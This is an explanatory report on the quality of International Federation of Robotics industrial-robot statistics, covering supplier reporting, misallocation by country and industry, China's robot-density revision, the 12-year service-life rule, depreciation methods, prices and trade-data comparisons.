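# The quality of International Federation of Robotics data and how it compares with firm-level robot data

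## How the IFR counts robots from supplier reports

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robotics industry's trade association, publishes yearly counts of industrial robots by country, by the industry that uses them and by the work they do. The series goes back to 1993. The IFR counts a machine as an industrial robot if it is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three axes, used in industrial automation. Typically it is a jointed arm that welds car bodies or lifts parts in and out of a press. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, and had about 5 million in use at the end of the year, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the IFR's September 2026 press release for its yearly report *World Robotics*.

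The IFR began in 1987 as an umbrella organization for national robotics associations. The United Nations had collected robot statistics since 1973 and handed the work to the IFR between 2003 and 2005 (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider 2021, *Tracking the Rise of Robots*). Since 2003, the IFR's Statistical Department has been based in Frankfurt at the VDMA, the German mechanical engineering association. The IFR now represents over 90 national associations, research institutes and robot suppliers, but companies that only use robots cannot join. A committee of suppliers decides how to classify machines and customers in the statistics.

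Most economic research on robots uses these counts. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) uses them to study how robots affect productivity, and *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) uses them to study how robots affect employment and wages in US labour markets. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022) argue in *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, the journal version of their survey, that no other reliable source covers so many countries in a comparable format over so long a period. In May 2020 the IFR publicly disputed Acemoglu's estimate of the jobs lost to automation, as Crowe (2020) reported in *Robots vs. jobs*.

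The survey by Jurkat and two colleagues is the fullest account of the data from outside the Statistical Department, though the group had close ties to it. Schneider was affiliated with the VDMA when they wrote the survey, and the IFR now lists Anne Jurkat on the department's staff. These ties gave them access to internal documents, and they are frank about the faults they found.

### One robot's way to the factory

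A robot producer might sell a welding arm to a system integrator in Germany, a company that builds robots into complete production cells and sells the cells to final users. The integrator adds conveyors and other equipment, programs the cell and delivers it to a car-parts plant in Slovakia. The IFR's figures depend on what the producer reports, and nobody surveys the plant.

The producer is supposed to find out the country where each robot is installed, its application and the end user's industry. Christopher Müller, who directs the Statistical Department, calls this the point of installation in the sources and methods chapter of *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025). The producer then fills in two questionnaires. One asks for the year's installations by country and application, the other by country and customer industry, and each has six sheets, one for each mechanical type of robot. An articulated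 robot that does arc welding in a Slovak metal car-parts plant should therefore appear once under arc welding and once under metal car parts. Because nothing links the two entries, the questionnaires can show how many arc-welding robots were installed in Slovakia and how many robots were installed in Slovak car-parts plants, but not how many arc-welding robots were installed in those plants.

Suppliers that belong to the IFR must submit data. The IFR invites all other suppliers to take part and gives them the resulting statistics free in return. For the survey of 2025 installations, it also asked separately about cobots, robots designed to work alongside people, and about robot arms on mobile bases.

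National associations also send data to the IFR. The Japan Robot Association (JARA) provides consolidated worldwide figures for Japanese companies, and the Association for Advancing Automation (A3) provides shipment figures for North American companies. The IFR's Statistical Department uses such figures to check suppliers' own reports and to fill in data for companies that don't report to it directly. When staff combine the two sources, they have to remove overlaps to avoid counting robots twice. For instance, a robot that a Japanese company ships to Ohio could appear in both Japanese export data and American shipment data.

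According to Jurkat and colleagues, the department checks whether a supplier's country totals agree across the two questionnaires for each robot type, and whether the merged data agree with the national associations' numbers. A final automated step withholds any figure based on reports from fewer than four companies.

These checks are useful, but they catch some mistakes much better than others. If the producer of the welding arm mistakenly believes that it stayed in Germany, both questionnaires will place it there and the totals will agree. The comparison with national associations is also less independent than it looks because, as Müller explains, the associations' data come from robot producers too.

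The IFR produces two basic series from these data. Installations are robots newly delivered to users in a year. The operational stock is the estimated number of robots in use at year-end. The IFR computes the stock from past installations by assuming that a robot lasts 12 years, except for Japan, where JARA supplies the figure.

### Shipments, re-exports and unknown users

For its installation figures, the IFR would like to count robots when they start work in a factory. Müller acknowledges that the department also accepts shipments, because many suppliers only know when and where they shipped the robots.

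One consequence is that robots can be counted before they start work. A robot shipped in December may spend the winter in a container, in a warehouse or on an integrator's shop floor, and so count as an installation in a year when it produced nothing. This has little effect on the stock over a decade, since a robot that enters the count a year early also leaves it a year early. It matters more for studies of yearly changes, especially around a recession, when half-finished projects may sit idle.

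Errors in a robot's location are worse because they don't even out over time. If the German integrator sends its cell to Slovakia but the producer reports the robot as shipped to Germany, the IFR counts it in the wrong country for as long as it stays in the stock. Müller calls shipment data "error-prone" for robots that pass through integrators, because integrators often export the systems they build. A multinational would cause the same error if it took delivery at its headquarters and forwarded the robots to a plant abroad. A real example comes from North America, where, according to Jurkat and colleagues, suppliers shipped robots to the United States first and the robots then went on to Canada and Mexico.

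How good the information is depends on the sales channel, and the pattern is not quite what one would guess:

| Route from producer to user | What the producer tends to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sale | Country and date, fairly well | Application, when buyers program the robot themselves |
| Through an integrator | Whatever the integrator agrees to pass on | Re-export; confidentiality agreements with the end user |
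| Through a retailer | The retailer's address | Final country, industry and application |
| Through a wholesaler and then an integrator or retailer | Very little | All of the above |

Large integrators often contract for a yearly quota and then order the robots through an online system, without dealing with a salesperson. Unless the system records the final user, the producer has to ask afterwards, and Müller concedes that it can hardly verify the answer. Producers that do their own integration know much more about the final user because they deal with the factory directly.

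Müller does not quantify any of these errors, but their direction is easier to work out. Re-exports don't change the world total, but they raise the counts for countries with many integrators and lower them for countries that import finished production lines. When the final user is unknown, the robot still counts towards the country total but is classed as "unspecified", so the counts for individual industries are too low.

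Some robots in China may never enter the count. The China Robot Industry Alliance (CRIA) provides the figures for Chinese suppliers in their home market, but legal restrictions allow it to report only its own members' numbers. A Chinese manufacturer that is outside the alliance and doesn't report directly to the IFR has no obvious way into the statistics. This matters because Chinese manufacturers supply so many of the world's new robots. By the IFR's count, China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, and Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of them, nearly a third of all installations worldwide. CRIA's export figures are less detailed than its domestic ones, giving country and robot type but not industry or application.

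### Robot density and its denominator

Robot density is the number of robots in the operational stock per 10,000 persons employed, usually in manufacturing. Newspapers and ministries prefer it to other IFR figures because it lets them rank countries of different sizes. Density is affected by errors in both the stock and the employment statistics, which arrive late. Müller warns that the employment figures are often preliminary or estimated, and that the IFR revises densities when better ones appear.

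Those revisions can be enormous. In the 2025 report Scheuter (2025), in *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots*, gave China 567 robots per 10,000 persons employed, the third-highest density in the world and well above Germany's 449. The Chinese stock behind that number was 2,027,190 robots, according to IFR's *Executive Summary WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). Dividing the stock by the density gives the workforce that the IFR must have assumed:

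2,027,190 ÷ 567 × 10,000 ≈ 36 million people.

That is far too few. China's 2023 census found 105 million employees in manufacturing and another 18 million self-employed. *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a blog post by ameliakmichael, had done the same calculation for 2023 and got about 37 million. It identified a likely source for the low figure in the Chinese statistical yearbook, a series for "urban non-private units" that leaves out private companies.

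In April 2026 the IFR switched to updated labour data from China's statistics bureau. IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gives China's new density for 2024 as 166. China dropped from third place to 22nd, behind the United States at 307, and the world average fell from 177 to 132. The count of robots in China stayed at about 2 million. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International welcomed the correction and said people would have to rethink how they see China as a robot power (quoted in Demaitre, 2026, *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*).

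The blogger's corrected estimate was 167, and in an update to the post the blogger presents the IFR's 166 as near-confirmation. The match is partly luck, because the 167 divides the 2023 stock by the 105 million employees, while the 166 is for 2024, when the stock was larger. The IFR's figure implies a workforce of about 122 million, which is close to the census total with the self-employed included. With employees alone, the 2024 density would be about 193. Even after the correction, China's figure therefore varies by about 15% depending on who counts as a manufacturing worker. The blogger seems right to recommend taking the stock from the IFR and calculating density separately, with employment data that treat all countries alike.

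### What counts as an industrial robot

The IFR's definition follows an international standard, ISO 8373, with some refinements. "Reprogrammable" means that a user can change the robot's motions without physically altering the machine. "Multipurpose" means that the user can adapt it to a different application, with physical alterations if necessary. Each condition excludes a good deal of factory automation.

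The IFR classes Amazon's warehouse robots as service robots, which it covers in a separate report, because they carry goods and have no arm to manipulate them. They would not have entered the industrial count even if they had been sold openly. Critics of the IFR's data nevertheless cite Amazon more often than any other case. Amazon bought the robots' maker, Kiva Systems, in 2012 and kept the output for its own warehouses, while the IFR counts only robots that suppliers sell on the open market. The critics concluded that its statistics had missed more than 200,000 robots by the end of 2019, but Jurkat and colleagues rightly call the example misplaced.

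The general criticism still holds, however. The statistics miss industrial arms that a company builds for its own production lines. The industrial series also excludes many mobile robots. Amazon now reports operating more than a million robots, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a number equal to a fifth of the world's stock of industrial robots. The industrial series is therefore not a suitable measure of warehouse automation.

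When an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, Müller counts the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot.

Whether the IFR counts a machine that serves another machine depends on what controls it. A wafer handler, which moves silicon discs around a chip factory, counts because it has its own control system, even though it does one narrow job. A loader that feeds a machine tool doesn't count if it was designed for that machine and the machine controls it. An ordinary six-axis arm that does the same job does count, and the IFR has an application class for it. Two plants can therefore automate the same task to the same degree but have different robot counts. The same rule excludes automated storage systems and dedicated equipment for assembling circuit boards.

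The IFR counts a robot bartender built around an industrial arm in both its industrial and service robot statistics. Since the 2024 data, the industrial statistics have listed such robots as a separate application class, so users can exclude them.

### The IFR's case for its data

Müller defends the data by saying that they cover "almost the whole population" of robots, thanks to constant observation of the market and cooperation with national associations, and that the department can check its two streams of data against each other. Jurkat and colleagues put coverage at more than 90% of the world market, a figure they take from Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2020 article. That figure may still hold, but an estimate from 2020 or earlier is weak evidence about 2025, because the IFR reports that China's stock has grown by 21% a year since 2019, and the count in China depends on one association's membership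 list.

Near-complete coverage means that almost every robot producer reports to the IFR. If this is true, the world total should be close to the truth, and there is little reason to doubt the broad picture of growth or China's lead in the number of robots. The breakdown by country and industry depends on how much the producers could find out about where their robots are used.

The IFR's geographical classes exist, in Müller's words, "to create information about the robotics industry for the robotics industry", and Jurkat and colleagues observe that academic use has always come second. The method suits the industry's purposes. A sales manager who wants to know how many robots German customers ordered last year doesn't need to know that one customer is an integrator whose robot cell ends up in Slovakia. But an economist using the same data to compare robots and jobs in German and Slovak factories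 would count that robot in the wrong country.

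## Robots with no stated industry and countries whose coverage changed

Some robots in the IFR data are assigned to a country but not to an industry. Factories installed 542,076 robots in 2024, and the customer's industry is unknown for 73,277 of them, according to Müller. These make up 14% of the total and outnumber the known installations in food, plastics and chemicals combined. The share with no known industry used to be much larger, which matters because some of the best-known studies use old data. Graetz and Michaels, for example, covered 1993 to 2007.

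Most of what outsiders know about these gaps comes from Jurkat and colleagues. The group has ties to the IFR, but it calculated the shares of robots with no stated industry from the IFR's data, so anyone with a licence to the data can check them.

### How a robot loses its industry

Sometimes the supplier never learns who the final user is. In other cases the IFR has the information but cannot publish it, because its compliance rule requires every published figure to be based on reports from at least four companies. If only two companies sold robots to a country's drug makers, each could subtract its own sales from the published total and learn the other's. The Statistical Department has enforced the rule automatically since 2015, for data from 2014 onwards. It did not change the data for earlier years, so studies that end before 2014 are unaffected.

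Jurkat and colleagues use pharmaceuticals to explain what happens to a figure that fails the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three suppliers report 40 robots for class 19, pharmaceuticals and cosmetics. Three is too few, so the department moves the 40 robots to class 229, "chemical products, unspecified", and records zero for class 19. If class 229 still has fewer than four suppliers, the department moves the robots to class 91, "all other manufacturing branches", and records zero for class 229 too. If class 91 also fails, the robots go to class 99, "unspecified". The country's total does not change.

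These false zeros can't be distinguished from real ones in the country's installation figures. A zero for pharmaceuticals may mean that drug makers bought no robots, or that they bought 40 from three suppliers. If a fourth supplier sells them one robot the next year and the others repeat their sales, the series jumps from 0 to 41, which an economist could easily mistake for a burst of automation.

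Class 91 is meant to cover miscellaneous manufacturing and machinery repair, but it also includes hidden robots from other industries. Food, textiles and paper have no unspecified subclass, so their hidden robots are counted directly in class 91. Growth in class 91 may therefore be unrelated to miscellaneous manufacturing.

The rule applies to installations but not to the operational stock. The data can therefore show no installations in a country's industry in a year when its stock grew. Economists who build their own stocks from the installation figures include these false zeros, so the IFR's own industry stocks are safer in this respect from 2014 onwards.

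For small markets, the department also combines countries. It publishes Australia's and New Zealand's industry and application figures only as combined figures, because moving figures one at a time would leave almost everything in either country unspecified. Combining the countries means that more figures cover at least four suppliers. The department likewise combines Bosnia-Herzegovina, Croatia, Serbia and Slovenia as "Balkan Countries". Jurkat and colleagues write that the department hides all of a country's installations in such cases, while Müller mentions only the breakdowns by industry and application.

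Neither mechanism applies to regions, continents or the world, so country figures since 2014 no longer add up to the regional ones. If too few suppliers sold robots to Canadian makers of household appliances, for example, the data show a zero for appliances in Canada, but the figure for North America still includes the Canadian robots. Adding up the United States, Canada and Mexico then gives too few robots in appliances and too many in "electrical/electronics unspecified". Researchers who need a regional total should take it from the regional series. The difference between that series and the sum of the countries roughly measures how many robots the department has moved.

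The rule doesn't hide any data at world level, so the 73,277 robots with no stated industry in 2024 are those whose industry the suppliers didn't know or didn't report.

### How many robots have no industry

Between 1993 and 2019, an average of 45.2% of a country's robot stock had no industry, according to Jurkat and colleagues. For the world stock they give 19.7%. The two figures differ because the first gives every country the same weight in every year, while the second weights countries by their robots. New Zealand, where 87.4% of robots were unspecified on average, counts as much in the first figure as Germany, where only 5.0% were. In the world figure, Germany's much larger stock swamps New Zealand's. Japan brings the world figure down further, since it had a large stock from the start and almost no unspecified robots. (The group left Japan out of the country average because its series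 has other problems.)

The 19.7% is therefore the relevant figure for studies of world totals, while the problem in a regression that weights every country equally is closer to the 45.2%. Both figures count only class 99, so a robot counts as classified even if its supplier reported "chemical products" without saying which.

The average share of robots with no stated industry across countries fell from 74.3% in 1993–2004 to 33.9% in 2005–2019. Müller's account of the IFR's sources helps explain the drop. Before 2004 the IFR relied on national associations for a handful of countries, and for the rest it had data from only a few suppliers. In 2005 suppliers began to report consolidated figures by country, industry and application, which gave many countries their first usable breakdown. Only eight countries have industry data for the whole period: Germany, Spain, France, Italy, the United Kingdom,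 Sweden, Finland and Norway.

A country's long-run average share of robots with no stated industry is a poor guide to the quality of its recent data. The average is 4.1% for France, 4.6% for Spain and 62.8% for the United States. But the American average includes early years in which every robot was unspecified, and the share later fell as low as 9.6%. The French share rose from zero to about 13% in 2019. Germany's also reached about 13% that year, and Italy's reached 24%. At its best, the American breakdown by industry was therefore more complete than the French or German one of 2019.

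The rise in Germany, France and Italy began around 2005, so the compliance rule can't have caused it. Given the timing, the change of sources probably did. The national associations either knew their home markets better than the suppliers did or were more willing to guess.

More recent figures cover worldwide installations, not stock, so they don't extend the same series. By Müller's counts, robots with no stated industry made up 17% of installations in 2022 and 2023 and 14% in 2024.

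### Car tyres and the standard classification

Even when a robot's industry is known, the IFR's industry classes don't quite match other classifications. Economists usually want to compare robots with workers or output, and data on these often follow the International Standard Industrial Classification (ISIC). The IFR based its classes on ISIC but split them more finely where robot makers have many customers, especially in the car industry.

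ISIC classes tyre factories under rubber and plastics, whatever vehicle the tyres are for. The IFR does the same for bicycle tyres but puts car tyres under automotive parts, in class 2932. A researcher who divides the IFR's automotive robots by the workers ISIC classes as automotive therefore counts the robots in car-tyre plants but not the staff. This overstates robot density in the car industry and understates it in rubber and plastics.

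Jurkat and colleagues provide a table for converting one system into the other, in which they move all of class 2932 back to rubber and plastics. This classifies tyres correctly but misclassifies the bumpers in the same class, which ISIC counts as vehicle parts. No rearrangement of the published classes places both correctly. The problem does not affect figures for manufacturing as a whole, where the two systems agree.

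In 2018 the IFR also changed its own classes, moving robots for unidentified car parts into the class for automotive parts. This raised the 2018 count for automotive parts independently of any new purchases, but it did not affect the total for the wider automotive class.

### Breaks in the country series

Some series change their meaning partway through, and others contain zeros that can't be true. The main cases that Jurkat and colleagues list are these:

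| Country | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Figures up to 2010 include Canada and Mexico | Split the old totals by later country shares |
| Australia | Figures before 2005 include New Zealand | Split the old totals in the same way |
| Japan | Figures before 2001 include dedicated robots | Leave Japan out, or use recent years only |
| Russia | Major reclassification of data from the former USSR | Leave Russia out |
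| Austria | Industry stocks are zero in 2003 | Rebuild the stocks from installations |
| Taiwan | Industry stocks are zero from 1993 to 1999 | Rebuild the stocks from installations |
| South Korea | Industry stocks are zero from 2001 to 2003 | Rebuild the stocks from installations |

The American break matters most for research on jobs, since much of it concerns the United States. To separate the three countries, Jurkat and colleagues apply the average American share of North American installations in 2011–2013 to earlier years. This works if the share was stable, but if Mexican factories had been catching up, it gives the United States too few robots in the 1990s. Müller notes that before 2004 the North American figures covered only companies that belonged to the regional association, so even the combined series isn't consistent.

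Japan's figures took longer to become comparable with other countries'. The early ones include dedicated robots, machines built to serve one other machine, which the IFR excludes elsewhere. The Japanese association stopped counting new dedicated robots in 2001, but the old ones stayed in the stock until the end of their assumed lives. Jurkat and colleagues think comparisons with other countries have been more reliable since at least 2010, but they still exclude Japan from their country calculations. Researchers who do the same leave out a country that had a tenth of the world's robots in 2024.

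The zeros in Austria, Taiwan and South Korea are easier to deal with. A country's car industry is not going to lose all its robots one year and regain them the next, and the installation figures show that factories were still buying robots. Researchers may miss the error if they run a regression without first looking at the series, where it is easy to see.

### Filling in the missing industries

Dropping every unspecified robot would make most industries look less automated than they are. Jurkat and colleagues spread these robots over the industries instead. For each country, they calculate the average share of each industry in the years with a breakdown and divide the unspecified robots in those proportions:

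estimated robots in an industry = known robots + (industry's average share × unspecified robots).

In years with no breakdown at all, the known number is zero and the method divides up the country's entire total.

In 2024, the food industry accounted for 20,792 of the 468,799 robots installed worldwide with a known industry, or 4.4%. Allocating the 73,277 unspecified robots by that year's shares, for simplicity, would add about 3,250 to the food industry's count and bring it to roughly 24,000. If all the unspecified robots were in food plants, the count would be 94,069, which is implausible but not ruled out by the published data. Assigning all the unspecified robots to a single industry would multiply the food industry's count by 4.5 but the car industry's by only 1.6, so the missing information creates the most relative uncertainty for industries with few robots.

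This method assumes that the unclassified robots have the same mix of industries as the classified ones. There is some reason to doubt this, because suppliers know least about robots sold through retailers and integrators. If small food or furniture firms buy through these channels more often than carmakers do, the method assigns too many robots to the car industry and too few to food and furniture.

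The method also assumes that each country's mix of industries stays constant over time. This does little harm when a few robots have no stated industry, but a lot when all of them do. In a year with no breakdown, every industry receives a fixed share of the national total, so every industry's robot count grows at the same rate. For the early American years, such data contain no information beyond the national total, so they can't show which industries automated faster.

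### Whether a well-known result survives

In *Robots at Work?*, Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) tested how much Graetz and Michaels's findings depend on the choice of industries. They did not vary the treatment of robots with no stated industry, but their results are relevant to it.

Graetz and Michaels compared 14 industries across a group of rich countries and concluded that robots raised productivity and wages and lowered prices. Several of those industries barely used robots. In agriculture, the number of robots per million hours worked rose from 0.01 in 1993 to 0.04 in 2007, while in transport equipment it rose from 5.36 to 13.42.

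Changes as small as agriculture's mattered because Graetz and Michaels ranked the industries of all the countries together by their change in robot use and used the ranks in their analysis. In the first version of their paper, from February 2021, Bekhtiar and colleagues showed how much this distorts the differences between industries. The 5th and 95th percentiles are equally far from the median in ranks, but an industry at the median had added only 0.087 more robots per million hours than one at the 5th percentile, while one at the 95th had added 7.823 more than one at the median.

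Ranking keeps a few extreme values from dominating the results, but it magnifies small errors at the bottom of the scale. Nine extra robots would move an industry with about 60,000 workers, who together work 100 million hours a year, from the 5th percentile to the median. An error of that size is plausible because so many robots have no stated industry.

Bekhtiar and colleagues then kept only manufacturing and mining and added controls for trade and the age of the workforce. Their preferred estimate of the effect on labour productivity was 0.61, compared with 1.21 for all industries, and was still statistically significant. The effect on prices also shrank by nearly half and was no longer significant. The effect on wages, which was positive in the original study, became negative. In a more cautious calculation that follows the original study's method, they estimated the contribution of robots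 to productivity by 2007 at about 3.5%, compared with Graetz and Michaels's estimate of 5.1%.

Bekhtiar and colleagues were harsher in the February version, where they wrote that the effects "collapse" among industries that really use robots, although the productivity effect came back once they controlled for workers' age. The December revision, which reports a smaller productivity effect, is the fairer summary. They published the paper in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2024.

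The finding that robots raised productivity therefore looks fairly robust, but the size of the effect depends heavily on industries with hardly any robots, and for wages even the sign depends on those industries. A separate test could show whether the results also depend on how the unspecified robots are assigned to industries. One could rerun the study with those robots left out, with them spread proportionally, and with them concentrated in the industries that suppliers know least about.

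## Estimating how many robots are in use and what they are worth

Suppliers report robot sales to the IFR, but it gets no reports of when factories scrap robots. It therefore estimates the operational stock by assuming that each robot lasts 12 years and adding up the last 12 years' installations. A robot installed in 2013 counted in full at the end of 2024 and not at all a year later. Economists call this one-hoss shay depreciation, or sudden retirement. The Japanese association adds up roughly ten years of installations instead, according to Jurkat and colleagues. If installations were constant, this would make Japan's stock about a sixth smaller than under the IFR's rule.

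### The evidence for 12 years

In 2000 the IFR and the United Nations ran a pilot study with major robot manufacturers. It suggested that the assumed service life of 12 years was too short and that the average was closer to 15. This is weak evidence today because the study is about 25 years old and manufacturers don't necessarily know when a customer stops using a robot.

Tax rules, by contrast, suggest shorter service lives. German firms write off robots over five years in the car industry and six in mechanical engineering, and the American schedule is five years. Müller thinks these periods are probably too short, because firms can refurbish robots and keep using them. A tax schedule also only sets how fast a firm may deduct a robot's cost, so it's a poor guide to how long the robot will last.

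Low-cost robots are a more serious problem for the 12-year rule. Müller expects them to last less than five years and to keep attracting customers with little or no experience with robots. If factories installed 1,000 robots a year, of which 200 lasted four years and the rest lasted 12, the true stock would settle at 10,400, while the IFR would report 12,000.

The IFR keeps the 12-year rule because it sees no feasible way to observe the world's robots directly in the foreseeable future. This explains why it has to assume a service life, but it doesn't support 12 years over 10 or 15.

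A rough calculation from the installations by continent in Müller's (2025) *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* shows how much the assumed service life matters. The IFR put the world stock at about 4.7 million robots at the end of 2024. The stock would have been about 4.3 million with a ten-year life and only about 2.5 million with a five-year life. A 15-year life would add the robots installed from 2010 to 2012. The IFR's figures imply that factories installed about 160,000 robots in 2012, and if they installed as many in each of the other two years, the stock would be about 5.1 million. Shortening the assumed life changes the estimate much more than lengthening it because factories bought far fewer robots in the early 2010s.

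The assumed lifespan of robots also affects comparisons between countries. If robots lasted five years instead of 12, a country with constant installations would lose 58% of its stock. A country whose installations had grown by 20% a year would lose only 33%, because most of its robots are new. A shorter lifespan would therefore increase the stocks of fast-growing markets relative to those of mature ones.

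### Sudden retirement or steady depreciation

Many economists replace the IFR's estimates of the robot stock with their own, using the perpetual inventory method. They start from an initial stock, add each year's installations and remove a constant percentage of the previous year's stock. Graetz and Michaels did this, and later papers usually use 10%, with 5% and 15% as alternatives.

Suppose a country starts with no robots and installs 1,000 a year. The methods then give these stocks:

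| Method | After 12 years | If installations continue indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| IFR rule, 12-year life | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Perpetual inventory, 5% | 9,190 | 20,000 |
| Perpetual inventory, 10% | 7,180 | 10,000 |
| Perpetual inventory, 15% | 5,720 | 6,670 |
| Sudden retirement after 5 years | 5,000 | 5,000 |

How the methods' estimates rank depends on the country's history of installing robots. After 12 years, the stock calculated with 5% depreciation is well below the IFR's, but it overtakes the IFR's in the 18th year because steady depreciation never fully removes old robots from the stock.

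The two methods also suit different questions. If robots really last 12 years, all 12,000 machines are still running at the end of the 12th year, so the IFR's rule is the better one for counting machines. The 9,190 is better understood as the equivalent number of new robots, since this method counts an old robot as less than a new one. Jurkat and colleagues object to sudden retirement because research on growth and productivity usually treats equipment as losing value every year. That is a good reason to use another method for measuring capital, but not for counting robots.

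### What the implicit depreciation rate measures

Jurkat and colleagues also calculated the depreciation rate that the IFR's stocks imply. If Rₜ is the stock at the end of year t and Iₜ is that year's installations, the implicit rate is

δₜ = 1 − (Rₜ − Iₜ) ÷ Rₜ₋₁.

The part in brackets is the number of robots that survive from the previous year. Under the 12-year rule, everything survives except the oldest year's installations, so Rₜ − Iₜ = Rₜ₋₁ − Iₜ₋₁₂. Substituting this into the first equation gives

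δₜ = Iₜ₋₁₂ ÷ Rₜ₋₁.

The implicit rate is therefore the number of robots installed 12 years ago divided by last year's stock. If installations are constant, the rate is one-twelfth, or 8.3%. It is lower if installations grow, because the oldest robots then make up a smaller part of the stock. Steady growth of 3% a year gives a rate of about 7%, and growth of 12% to 13% gives about 4%.

For 1993–2019, Jurkat and colleagues report an average depreciation rate of 4% across countries and 7% for the world stock. The gap reflects how the two figures are calculated and which countries they cover, not faster wear in the world as a whole. The country average is again unweighted, so new markets pull it down, because a series that starts with no robots shows no depreciation for its first 12 years. The world figure depends more on countries that already had many robots in 1993. It also includes Japan,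 which the country average excludes and where a ten-year life implies a rate of 10% when installations are constant.

The world rate has since fallen. Scheuter gives a stock of 4,663,773 robots for 2024, up 8.9% from 2023, and 542,076 installations. These figures imply that about 160,000 robots left the stock, a rate of roughly 3.8%. The rate was low because factories had bought few robots 12 years earlier, not because robots had become more durable. In 2033 the rule will remove the more than half a million robots that factories installed in 2021, whether or not they are still running.

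Jurkat and colleagues found that a stock built with 5% depreciation follows the IFR's stock more closely than one built with 10% or 15%. Because the IFR's stock is itself a calculation, this shows only that the two formulas give similar results when installations grow at the rate they did. It doesn't show that robots depreciate by 5% a year. If 5% of robots left service each year, regardless of age, the average robot would last 20 years, but the IFR's calculation assumes 12.

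### From the number of robots to their value

The IFR counts every robot as one, whether it is a small arm that places components on a circuit board or a large one that lifts car bodies, so equal numbers of robots can differ in value. Average prices give some idea of how much. Jurkat and colleagues calculated them by dividing each market's turnover by the number of robots delivered. In 2019 the average was about $21,700 in South Korea, $32,000 in China, $49,700 in Germany and $52,800 in North America.

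Scheuter reported 1,220 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in South Korea for 2024 and 449 in Germany, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. Valued at the 2019 prices, that is about $26 million of robots per 10,000 workers in South Korea and $22 million in Germany, so most of the gap disappears. Electronics is the largest customer industry in South Korea, and its plants probably buy many small arms. The comparison is crude because it applies one year's prices to robots of all ages, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating South Korea as almost three times as automated as Germany.

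The average prices are unreliable. Germany's fell by 37% between 2017 and 2019. Italy's rose from $63,000 in 2000 to $173,000 in 2008, and it is hard to believe that the price of a comparable robot rose that much. Changes in the mix of robots and in exchange rates affect the averages. The IFR also estimates the Chinese market values itself, while national associations report the others.

*Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), gives a newer worldwide figure, a record $16.7 billion for the market value of industrial robot installations. Dividing this by the number of robots installed in 2024, the latest year with published data at the time, gives about $30,800 per robot. The world total is also an extrapolation, from the values the IFR calculates for China, the United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea. These five countries bought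 80% of the robots installed in 2024.

Even an accurate robot price would leave out most of what the buyer pays. The IFR estimates that the robot makes up only about a third of the cost of the complete system. *Global Robots* (Leone, 2024), a study of the companies that sell robots, similarly attributes about two-thirds of the final price to integration services, citing earlier work by Leigh and Kraft. If the robot is a third of the cost, the 10,000 North American robots would belong to systems worth about $1.6 billion in total. Halving the price of robots would then reduce the cost of a system by only about 17% if nothing else became cheaper.

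### The discontinued price index

A falling average price can mean that robots have become cheaper or that customers are buying smaller ones. The IFR once tried to separate the two by publishing two robot price indices for 1990 to 2005, one not adjusted for quality and one that accounted for improvements.

Five multinational producers supplied list prices and technical characteristics for two clearly defined models each. The IFR divided a robot's cost into three parts. The control unit had a weight of 20%, and the IFR measured its price with the American price index for computers. The mechanical parts that improve over time, such as arms and drives, had a weight of 40%, and those that don't, such as casings, had the other 40%. For the improving parts, the IFR tracked the maximum load, accuracy, speed and reach, and assumed that costs rose in proportion to improvements in these characteristics.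 It could then estimate what a robot with 2005 characteristics would have cost in each earlier year.

At fixed exchange rates, the unadjusted index fell from 100 in 1990 to 53.5 in 2005, while the adjusted index fell to 22.1. Dividing 53.5 by 22.1 suggests that a robot of 2005 was worth about 2.4 robots of 1990. If a factory had replaced 100 robots from 1990 with 100 from 2005, the IFR would have recorded no change in the stock, but the quality-adjusted stock would have risen to about 240.

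Ignoring these improvements understates the growth in robot use. It also understates automation in countries and industries that bought most of their robots recently, relative to those with older machines. A shift towards smaller robots has the opposite effect, because the number of robots grows faster than their combined capacity. Jurkat and colleagues note that many of the robots sold in recent years are small and cheap, so it isn't obvious which effect is larger for that period.

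Extending the old index to the present would also be unsafe. The ratio of the two indices implies that quality improved by almost 9% a year from 1990 to 1999 but by only about 2% a year from 1999 to 2005. Progress may have slowed, but the IFR also joined two different surveys, one ending in 1999 and the other beginning in 2001, so part of the change may come from the method. The treatment of control units is questionable too, since a faster computer doesn't necessarily make a robot weld better. The IFR stopped producing the index because of the work involved and its confidentiality rules.

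### Comparing installations with trade data

Trade statistics record the value of robots and provide an outside check on the IFR's data. UN Comtrade, the United Nations' database of international trade, has a separate commodity code for industrial robots, with data from 1996. Jurkat and colleagues subtracted re-exports from each country's imports and compared the result with the IFR's installation figures. Across all countries and years, the correlation was 0.81 for import values in constant dollars but only 0.29 for the number of items.

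The results for individual countries are less tidy:

| Country | Correlation with import values | Correlation with import quantities |
|---|---|---|
| All countries and years | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Germany | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| France | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| United States | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Spain | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Malaysia | 0.83 | 0.15 |

The overall 0.81 partly reflects country size, since countries that install many robots also tend to spend a lot on imports, so it is weaker evidence that the IFR measures year-to-year changes accurately. In France and the United States, installations follow the number of imported robots much better than their value, although the quantity data cover fewer years.

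The quantities in trade data are still unreliable for comparing countries. Many are missing, and others are in kilograms or litres. Jurkat and colleagues used only those that count items, but some of these are implausible. Malaysia's net imports averaged 33,676 robots a year, compared with 684 installations in the IFR's data. In 2015 the difference between the two figures was 436,994, almost twice the IFR's count of robots installed worldwide that year. The most likely explanation is that the trade category is broader than the IFR's definition and includes other machines.

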